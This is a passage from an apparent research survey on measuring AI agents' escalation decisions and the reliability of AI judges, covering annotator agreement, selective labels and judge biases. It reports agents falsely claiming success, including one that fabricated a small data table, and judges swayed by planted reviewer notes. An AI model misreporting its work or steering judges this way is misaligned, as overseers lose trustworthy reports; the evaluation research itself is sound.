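The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line puts the escalation rate above half even at perfect accuracy. By the cost formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, while the smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, acted as if it were about 11 times as bad. The line is a rough summary, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

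The baseline prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a benchmark's labels depend on an unstated cost ratio, a model can score badly simply because its choices reflect a different one. Stating the ratio helped when the model could also reason. With both, GPT-5-mini made the cost-optimal choice 87% of the time at a ratio of 4 to 1, up from 65%.

The researchers also ran the models without the accuracy statement and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%), this inferred estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but on individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The method assumes that a model's own confidence affects escalation in the same way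 as an accuracy figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

Applying the threshold was much easier than knowing the accuracy, p. The researchers trained a Qwen model on worked examples of cost calculations, and it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt gave the accuracy. When the prompt didn't, the model made up a figure, and at a ratio of 4 to 1 it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. A person who writes a competence-based label also needs to know the accuracy, but may never have seen the agent work.

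In this study, a prediction is correct if it matches what people decided. That is reasonable for hotel bookings and films, where the goal is to predict the guest's or viewer's choice. It is less reasonable for loans, because the data contain the lender's decision on each application, which may have been a mistake. An agent would be marked wrong for favouring a sound applicant whom the lender had turned down, but would look accurate enough to act alone if it reproduced the lender's mistakes.

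### How far annotators agree

Several people independently labeled the same cases in two of the benchmarks already mentioned and in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents notice risks and respond to them. The alpha in the table is Krippendorff's, which is interpreted much like kappa.

| Source | What people labelled | Cases, each with three annotators | Agreement |
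|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Should the agent act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse? | 156 | Alpha 0.437 on four options, 0.543 on act or not |
| Sheshanarayana and Magar | Should the agent cooperate, refuse or escalate? | 600 | Pairwise kappa 0.84 to 0.91, alpha 0.874 |
| Shang and colleagues | What did the agent notice and do, and was it safe? | 243 | Alpha 0.742 |

Only the DiscernBench labels reach Caban's threshold of 0.80. The spread across studies could come from the written criteria, the scenario design or the choice of annotators. No study changed one of these while holding the others fixed, but the details of each study give some indication of the cause.

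Pochampally's annotators were three unpaid computer-science students who had not helped to build the benchmark. All three chose the same label in 79 scenarios, exactly two agreed in 70, and all three differed in 7. The annotators worked from written definitions of the four options, but the definition of asking permission amounts to "ask when permission is needed", so they had to decide for themselves when that was.

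Annotators disagree partly about how much initiative an assistant should take. DelegationBench has 12 pairs of scenarios in which the agent proposes the same action, but the user requests that action in one version and something narrower in the other. In one narrower version, the user asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. The share of votes for acting fell from 81% when the user had requested the action to 53% when they had not. It fell by 8 percentage points for one annotator and 58 for another. The majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 narrower versions.

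Carelessness probably played a part too. Twelve scenarios clearly lacked a fact the agent needed, like the one with two final reports. The majority label was "request information" in only eight of them and "act" in three, while all ten models that Pochampally tested recognised the gap every time. Practice rounds or more experienced annotators might have prevented such labels, but might not have settled the disagreement about the calendar.

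DiscernBench leaves its annotators much less room to disagree, because its rubric maps types of scenario to labels. The agent should cooperate with a legitimate request, refuse a request with hidden harm, and escalate an attempt to bypass required approval. If a request breaks a rule, the agent should refuse when it has the authority to do so and escalate when it doesn't. In one case, a chief pilot assigns a night passenger flight to a pilot who lacks the required night training on that aircraft. The label is "refuse", because the assigned pilot knows about the missing training and has the authority to turn the flight down.

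The scenarios and instructions also make agreement easier to reach than in ordinary work, where nobody has sorted the requests into types beforehand. The benchmark's scenarios are examples of cooperation, refusal and escalation from accident investigations and similar public reports, condensed by a language model. Each label covers a third of the cases. Annotators were told to rely on the stated context and set aside personal assumptions. Where refusing and reporting upwards would both be reasonable, the rubric requires them to choose the primary action.

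The AURA-Eval figure measures something different, since its annotators labelled what an agent had done rather than what it should do. The annotators agreed on the rubric before they started. The researchers later dropped eight of the 251 sampled items, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible, which removed some of the items most likely to cause disagreement. But they had also deliberately included items on which a panel of AI judges had split, which are probably harder for people too.

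The pooled alpha of 0.742 is also higher than the average of its three parts, which is 0.67. Agreement was 0.759 on whether the action was safe, 0.729 on the type of action and 0.512 on how far the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk. Pooling appears to raise the figure because it treats all 12 labels as one set, although someone judging safety could never have picked a label for risk recognition. This makes chance agreement look less likely than it was. Annotators from the same pool, following the same protocol, agreed much more on whether an action was safe than on what a passage of reasoning showed.

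A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to mark which of 56 agent actions somebody should have intervened on. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Pairwise kappa was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, where the negative value means agreement was worse than chance. These values are imprecise because there were so few flags, but they are far from those in DiscernBench.

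The labels in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) are at the other extreme. A fixed rule assigns them. The agent sees three items and an instruction, such as to ship the draft for Sam, and it should act if exactly one item fits and ask otherwise. Human annotators who checked the labels blind agreed with the rule at a kappa of 0.90 to 0.97.

The studies suggest that agreement between annotators depends heavily on whether the criteria and the scenario together determine an answer. There is less evidence about the choice of annotators. The students' mistakes on missing facts show that this choice matters, but nobody has given the same open-ended scenarios to experienced office managers, for example.

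### What tighter criteria leave out

Part of the agreement comes from narrowing the question. Zavattari and colleagues' rule determines whether a description picks out one item, but not whether the draft is ready to send or whether sending it would be hard to undo. A high score against such labels shows that an agent avoids pointless questions. It doesn't show good judgement about escalation in general, a limitation Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

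In Pochampally's tests with explicit rules, three models had to apply a written policy that determined the correct decision. They scored between 97% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. On the open-ended scenarios, the same models matched the annotators' majority only 60% to 73% of the time. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the written policy clearly removed most of the difficulty.

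A benchmark can have clear criteria and labels that people agree on, and still include cases that models get wrong. On DiscernBench, the majority label of the human annotators matched the official one in 96% of cases, while the best single model matched it in 73%. Some of that gap may come from the instructions, because the annotators received criteria for telling the three responses apart while the models' prompt had only a short definition of each. The models were also fairly old, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest.

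Whether narrowing is a loss depends on the use. If the shop wants to know whether its agent respects the $200 limit, a label derived from that limit is right. But agreement on a rule doesn't make the rule correct elsewhere. Sheshanarayana and Magar acknowledge that escalation boundaries vary between institutions, and staff at another airline might agree just as strongly on different labels. A label can also come from the template that generates the task, as in Sarkar's pilot, with no annotators who could disagree.

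With looser criteria, the score depends on who did the labelling. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one of Pochampally's annotators on 53% of scenarios and with another on 78%. The ranking of the ten models varied much less, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between annotators. Labels like these can support a claim that one model is closer to human judgement than another, but not that an agent "escalates correctly 78% of the time".

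Matching the labels also doesn't show that an agent responds to the right features. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule that requests information if it finds one of 15 phrases, asks permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It matched the annotators' majority on 69% of scenarios, better than eight of the ten models. DelegationBench can detect such a rule because it includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether a deleted file goes to the trash or is permanently erased. The keyword rule changed its decision in only 9 pairs (19%), while the models moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. The annotators' votes moved that way in only 20 pairs (42%), so a model that reacts to more pairs isn't necessarily closer to human judgement.

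The labels also apply to actions the benchmark proposes, whereas an agent has to choose its own. Every model in Pochampally's study stopped to ask less often when it carried out tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 48% to 4%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. Asking a model what it would do may be a poor way to predict how often it escalates when it acts.

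### Labels from real escalations

An agent's decision to escalate determines which outcomes anyone sees. This is a problem for a company that wants to label cases from its deployed agent's outcomes instead of using annotators. Such a company would use the cases sent to staff to learn when escalation was necessary, and complaints to learn when the agent should have escalated but didn't.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe this problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this matters for AI because the data available for testing a new system come from the decision process that the system would change.

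Nobody sees what an agent would have done with a case it escalates to a person, and errors in the cases it handles itself may go unnoticed. Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000 requests, escalates 200 and handles 800. The table shows the full results, including those the shop can't see.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handled the request | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Agent escalated, had it acted instead | 120 | 80 | 200 |

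Suppose the shop learns of 10 of the 40 errors through complaints. If it counts every escalation as justified and every known error as a missed escalation, it will calculate a precision of 100% and a recall of 200/210 = 95%. If the correct label is instead "escalate if the agent would get it wrong", the agent's precision is 80/200 = 40% and its recall is 80/120 = 67%, so it misses a third of the escalations it should make, rather than the 5% the shop calculated.

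The same records can also make it look safe to stop escalating. Known errors make up 1.3% of the handled requests, and even a perfect search would find errors in only 5% of them. If the agent had handled every request, it would have been wrong on 120, or 12%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses this distinction as two probabilities. Observed outcomes can be used to estimate P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of an event Y given what is known about a case, X, among cases that a person has already selected (D = 1). People usually want P(Y | X), the probability for all cases with those features.

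Without further assumptions, the shop can only set limits on the agent's error rate. Even if it found all 40 errors among the handled requests, the agent might have got all 200 escalated ones right or all of them wrong, so its error rate over all 1,000 requests could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives bounds for a related problem, and needs two assumptions to get a single figure: that cases with the same recorded features are alike whether or not anyone saw their outcomes, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

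Both assumptions are doubtful for the shop. The agent may escalate because of something in the conversation that no database field records, so an escalated $150 refund may well be harder than one the agent handled itself. And if the agent obeys its limit, it never handles a $400 refund, so there are no outcomes to learn from for refunds that large.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on some judges releasing many more defendants than others. It starts with the people whom a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and estimates how a predictive model would have performed if it had detained the riskiest of them. The shop could do something similar if its branches used different escalation settings and received requests at random. The comparison would still provide no information about the kinds of request that even the most permissive branch sends to staff.

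A more direct approach is to collect the missing outcomes. Before handing over each of the 200 escalated cases, the agent could record the action it would have taken, and staff could judge that action after resolving the request. However, Pochampally's results give reason to doubt that a proposed action always matches what an agent does when it has to act. For the other 800 cases, staff could review a random sample. A sample of 100 would contain about five errors on average, most of which nobody would otherwise have noticed.

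Without such reviews, an agent can look better because people watch it less. Zavattari and colleagues measure the burden of supervising an agent as (W + 2I)/N, where N is the number of episodes, W is how many the simulated overseer watched and I is how many times it intervened. A failure in an unwatched episode adds nothing to this measure, so they also report failure counts from runs in which the overseer watched every episode.

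The selection problem mostly doesn't affect labels based on authority. The shop can compare the $400 in the request with the $200 in the policy, and the label is the same whoever handled the case.

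## Controlled experiments on bias in AI judges

People who disagree about a label can usually explain why, but an AI judge's stated reasons may leave out what decided its verdict, so researchers test judges by experiment. They change one thing that should not matter, such as how polite the reply about the $400 refund is, keep the quality the same and see whether the verdict changes. If it changes more often than it does when the judge grades identical copies, the edit caused the difference. Counting how often a judge agrees with human labels cannot isolate the effect of politeness, because polite and curt episodes usually differ in other ways.

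The difficult part of these experiments is editing an answer without changing its quality. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o to polish answers, with instructions to change only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow. A model may not follow such instructions exactly, so some researchers have people check the results. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six graduate students compare 500 edited answers with the originals, three students to each pair, to check whether edits to length and tone had made the answers worse.

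An experiment like this measures how a trigger affects the judge's verdicts, but not how much the bias changes a real metric. Suppose courteous wording turns 30% of correct fails into passes. If 10% of the shop's episodes are unsafe and half of those end courteously, the bias adds 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, to the reported compliance. If 5% of the unsafe episodes end courteously, it adds 0.15 points. The 30% comes from the experiment, but the shop has to get the share of unsafe episodes, and the share of those that end courteously, from its own records.

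In most of the early experiments, judges compared two answers, but an agent usually gets a pass or a fail on a single episode, so the biases that matter are different.

| Bias | What the experimenter changes | Risk when a judge passes or fails one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | Which answer comes first | None, though the order of the scoring options can matter |
| Self-preference | Who wrote the answer | Present if judge and agent are related, but weaker than in comparisons |
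| Length and style | Padding, headings, polish | Present |
| Leniency towards confident wording | How sure the agent sounds | High |
| Framing | What the prompt says about the case | High |

### Order of answers

Zheng and colleagues (2023), whose MT-Bench helped make AI judges popular, reported that some judges favour an answer because of its position. Researchers test for this by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Who Judges Matters* on judges from four families of open-weight models. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when the judge was Gemma 2.

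Random inconsistency alone could not produce a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks answer A with probability p whatever the order, and the two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The order of the answers must therefore cause some of the reversals.

The direction and size of the bias depend on the judge. Awuni and colleagues' panel chose the first answer 78% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second. The order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries, and it picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in only 142 comparisons, and its preference for one position was much weaker. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the first answer's share of wins differed from an even split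 by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders of each pair and count a split verdict as a tie. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judge calls and discards any real preference the judge had on the pairs that split. A verdict that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping made no difference. On pairs that flipped, they matched it 47% to 51% of the time, partly because one of the two verdicts on such a pair has to be wrong.

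### A judge's own and related outputs

An AI judge shows self-preference when it favours its own output more than the quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked this bias to models' ability to recognise their own text. But a model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Opus as a judge ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, and the outside judges also ranked Opus first.

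Awuni and colleagues separate the two explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen family's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi family's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, also a 7.6-point difference. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers instead gives differences of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest.

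Across the four families, the average advantage was 6.7 points. No judge scored its own answers, so the advantage went to other models in the judge's family. Familiarity may explain part of it, because judges assigned each word fragment in those models' answers about twice the probability of one in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured advantage by 61%, although the adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity caused the advantage.

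Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer, and may pick its own wrong one more or less by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. They defined self-preference as

(probability of choosing its own wrong answer) − (probability of choosing another model's wrong answer),

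with the same competing answer in both cases. On a set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.3%, but that was only 6.5 points more than for other models' wrong answers. The researchers reran the set-ups of four earlier studies. On average, judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those set-ups measured, and half the results were no longer statistically significant.

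The evidence closest to agent scoring comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges decided whether an answer met one criterion at a time, such as "no commas", and a program determined the correct verdict. For each judge they calculated

(false-pass rate on its own outputs) / (false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs).

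A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following criteria, only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. On coding tests, most judges were clearly above 1, with ratios of 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, so a judge can have a large ratio and make few errors overall. When the researchers grouped the outputs by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group, so even if its mistakes are harder to spot than weaker models' mistakes, that probably doesn't fully explain its high ratio.

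A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, some models scored their own answers higher than such a panel did, by margins that can change a ranking. The gap was between 4 and 5 points out of 100 for GPT-5, after an adjustment for its general leniency, and nearly 11 points for one small Gemma model.

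Evidence of self-preference in newer judges is still mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven rated their own choices higher than others', but no significant self-preference remained after the analysis adjusted for quality and for two judges that gave inflated ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found self-preference in every judge, though its size depended on the measure. One GPT judge, Terra, had a negative score bias towards its own answers (−0.75 points) but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Teams can avoid most of this uncertainty by using a judge from a different model family than their agent.

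### Length, style and confident wording

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that add no content. Researchers test for it by padding an answer, but padding can change the answer's meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model used to pad sentences added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Human annotators found that 31 of 46 padded sentences had changed in meaning. A filter for such phrases cut this to 5 of 46, but the annotators still disagreed about whether the padding was harmless, and the researchers dropped their length tests. A judge that reacts to padding may therefore be reacting to a real change in meaning. Chen and colleagues also note that Norman and colleagues' audit found negligible length bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

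Formatting has a clearer effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with markdown text, which adds features such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs. The study also tested ways to reduce judges' biases, but for two judges, Gemini Pro and GPT-4o, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

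For agents, the most worrying surface feature is a confident ending. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, where an agent reports finishing a task it failed. Judges gave confidently worded transcripts failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those of transcripts that admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. The study compared existing transcripts and did not rewrite their endings, so other differences between the transcripts could explain part of the gap. The judges also seemed to treat long, complicated sequences of tool calls as evidence of completion, even if none of the calls changed anything.

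In practice, the judges were poor at detecting false successes. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the study measured how often a judge gave a higher failure score to a false success than to a real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Five judges were tested with various prompts, and no combination scored above 0.65. Telling the judge exactly what the agent should have done lowered Claude Sonnet's score from 0.640 to 0.632. On AppWorld, another agent benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 with no task description and 0.274 with a checklist, both worse than guessing.

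### Layout of the prompt and the answer

A judge that scores one episode at a time can still show position bias, because it chooses from a list of scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges use a five-point scale and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. The order of the scores changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

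Limiting the judge to two options, such as pass and fail, doesn't remove the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and largest with two or nine. If a prompt asks about several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also shifts the scores. As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose averaging the scores from several random orders. Among judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Agreement with human ratings rose mainly for judges that had been strongly biased.

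The layout of an answer can also affect a judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built by the US research organisation RAND, that automatically edits a benchmark's answers and then tests a judge on them. Some edits change only blank lines, spacing or indentation. Others paraphrase the answer, lengthen or shorten it, or rewrite it so that the verdict should reverse. The team tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ten items from each of three benchmarks, and concluded that layout changes reduced the judges' performance more than paraphrasing did.

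That conclusion looks shaky. On student essays, which the judges graded from 1 to 6, average accuracy was 35% to 53% after layout changes and 60% after a paraphrase. But the judges averaged just 37.5% on exact copies of the essays, so most of the apparent loss of accuracy was present without any layout change. On FORTRESS, a set of questions about misuse of AI, average accuracy was higher after layout changes (73% to 83%) than after a paraphrase (58%). With ten items, a single verdict changes a judge's score by ten percentage points.

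Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, accept that judges are sensitive to format and adjust the scores for it. They reformat the answers, measure how far the scores move, pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. They choose the amounts so that, with a stated probability, the remaining effect of reformatting stays below a stated limit. With four older judges, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method removes false precision from a leaderboard, but the shop can't use it to find which refund the judge misread. The guarantee covers only the batch of answers tested and edits no more disruptive than the ones measured.

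### A false note from an earlier reviewer

Giving a judge tools can make it less dependent on appearances, because it can query the database, open files and run tests instead of only reading the transcript. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges resist confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit a conclusion already suggested.

The experiment used four judges and about 980 agent runs from five sets of tasks, which covered databases, file systems, web research, terminal work and SWE-bench Verified. Programs had already determined whether each run succeeded. Each judge first scored a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then scored the same run three more times with one sentence added to its instructions. The sentence said that a domain expert had screened the run and was confident about a result, which always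 contradicted the judge's first verdict.

In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a Postgres database. Without a note, Claude checked the database, found all 200 records and correctly passed the run, with a stated confidence of 0.99 in its verdict. Given a note that the agent had failed, Claude made the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and wrongly failed the run, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict.

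The note overturned an average of 31% of verdicts that had been correct, across the 20 combinations of judge and task set. The rate ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified to 77% for Qwen3-235B on the database tasks, though the 77% comes from only 47 runs.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if only correct verdicts are contradicted | Accuracy if every verdict is contradicted |
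|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note but the least accurate when the note contradicted only its correct verdicts. Someone choosing a judge by its accuracy without the note would therefore have picked the one that was easiest to mislead.

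Changing a verdict because an expert disagrees may be reasonable, since experts are often right and the judge could not check that this one was invented. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was right only when that verdict was wrong, which was in about a quarter of the runs. Notes from competent reviewers would presumably be right more often and do less harm. The change is harder to justify in the Postgres case, because the judge already had the records that settled the question.

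The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a run contained, then read a note and revised its list. It added 46% to 65% of the unmarked types when the note asserted that those errors were present, but 22% to 24% when the note only asked it to check for them. It added 80% when the claim was credited to a domain expert and 38% when it was credited to an earlier AI judge. In the main experiment, a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run still overturned 11% of correct verdicts.

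On four of the five task sets, all but SWE-bench Verified, the note caused false fails more easily than false passes. But the false passes could be serious. In one run, an agent was supposed to analyse about 240,000 current salaries in a company database, but it made up a table of 12 rows and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge compared the made-up table with the real one and rated the work 25% complete. Given a note that the work was complete, the judge never queried the real table and rated the work 95% complete.

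The Claude judges usually erred in a different way. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped early or made up a reason. A panel of three AI models sorted the reversals into these types, so the percentages also depend on AI judges. For both Claude models, reversals were more common in longer investigations. Hard cases may take longer and be easier to overturn, but the pattern does not support the idea that telling a judge to look harder will fix the problem.

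Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The table also includes helpful reversals, where the note led the judge to correct a wrong verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful reversals, before and after | Helpful reversals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Written advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
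| A checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| A second review of every fail | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The simplest remedy worked best, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it would probably work less well against an unexpected kind. Losing helpful reversals matters less than it seems, since only about a third of helpful reversals came from better investigation. The shop could keep staff comments and earlier verdicts out of the prompt until the judge has given its own verdict. Besides making honest mistakes, people can also write text specifically to sway a judge.

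### Changing something that matters

A judge that passed every episode would do perfectly on all the tests above, because no edit would change its verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore add the reverse test, in which the experimenter changes something that matters and the verdict should change too. In the shop example, the experimenter would raise the refund from $150 to $400 and leave every other word the same.

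Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader, such as by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or stronger, by removing a "may". Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether the claim itself had changed. The researchers kept only the edits that most of the three people agreed had worked as intended, which were 246 of the 288 that should change the verdict and 96 of the 190 that should not.

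A judge can look sensitive simply because it changes its verdict often. To prevent this, the researchers asked seven judges for graded scores and set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate on the edits that mattered, at 56.1%. Judges changed their verdict on 44.5% of the edits that turned a claim about "some" cases into one about "all", but on only 21% of those that removed "may".

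Several of the seven were small, cheap models, and the edits were subtle. A $400 payment against a $200 limit is a much more obvious violation than a missing "may", so the 31.9% isn't an estimate for refunds. But the experiment does show that a judge can pass the usual bias tests and still miss most of what it is supposed to detect.

Dev and colleagues ran a version of the reverse test on agents. They took 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and had a model edit them to break the scoring rules. People then had to correct 14 of the 16 edits. Three judges each recognised 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11. When the edits instead made transcripts comply with the rules, Opus was right on 15 of 16 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12. Opus therefore leaned towards false passes and Gemini towards false fails, but these differences come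 from three or four transcripts.

Experiments that plant faults can also overstate how well a judge detects them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A fairly small judge, which received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. These faults didn't alter the final reply, so the judge's input was the same with and without them, and it must have flagged the original correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the original runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero here. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

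## Studies of how often AI judges agree with people

Edited answers and planted faults show what can mislead a judge, but a team that plans to use one also needs to know how well it judges ordinary episodes. To test this, people usually label a sample of episodes, the judge scores the same sample, and the team reports how often the judge and the people agree.

A judge's percentage agreement with people means little without the base rate, which is how common each verdict is in the sample. When failures are rare, a judge that passes everything scores well. Readers also need to know how often the people agreed with each other, because no judge can agree with both reviewers when they gave the same episode opposite verdicts. If staff leave out the episodes they can't decide about, the sample may be easier than the judge's real work, and the judge will look better in the test than in use.

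### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collecting about 541,000 verdicts. In all three benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, and allows ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is correct rather than which one people liked. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

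| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.8% to 85.1% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 64.5% to 96.4% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 82.9% to 95.6% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points |

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap between raw agreement and kappa, can't fully explain the gap on MT-Bench. They put chance agreement there at about a third, since there are three possible verdicts. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78, but the judges with about 85% raw agreement had kappas near 0.48. Ties probably account for the rest of the gap. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them, and the judges apparently often disagreed with people about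 which answers were tied.

On an even choice between two answers, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement. Raw agreement is then higher than kappa by 1 − p, the judge's error rate. The differences on RewardBench are fairly close to this, so the two statistics give much the same information there.

A judge's repeatability did not reliably predict its agreement with people. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench. But it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench (0.29). Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, with an alpha of 0.958, and had the highest kappa on JudgeBench.

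The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Part of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. But the benchmarks also measure different things. Llama matched people's preferences on MT-Bench slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did (84.1% compared with 83.6%), but picked the correct answer on JudgeBench far less often (66.4% compared with 81.2%). A team that chose Llama for its MT-Bench score could therefore find it unreliable at judging whether a refund was correct.

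### Tool calls without an answer key

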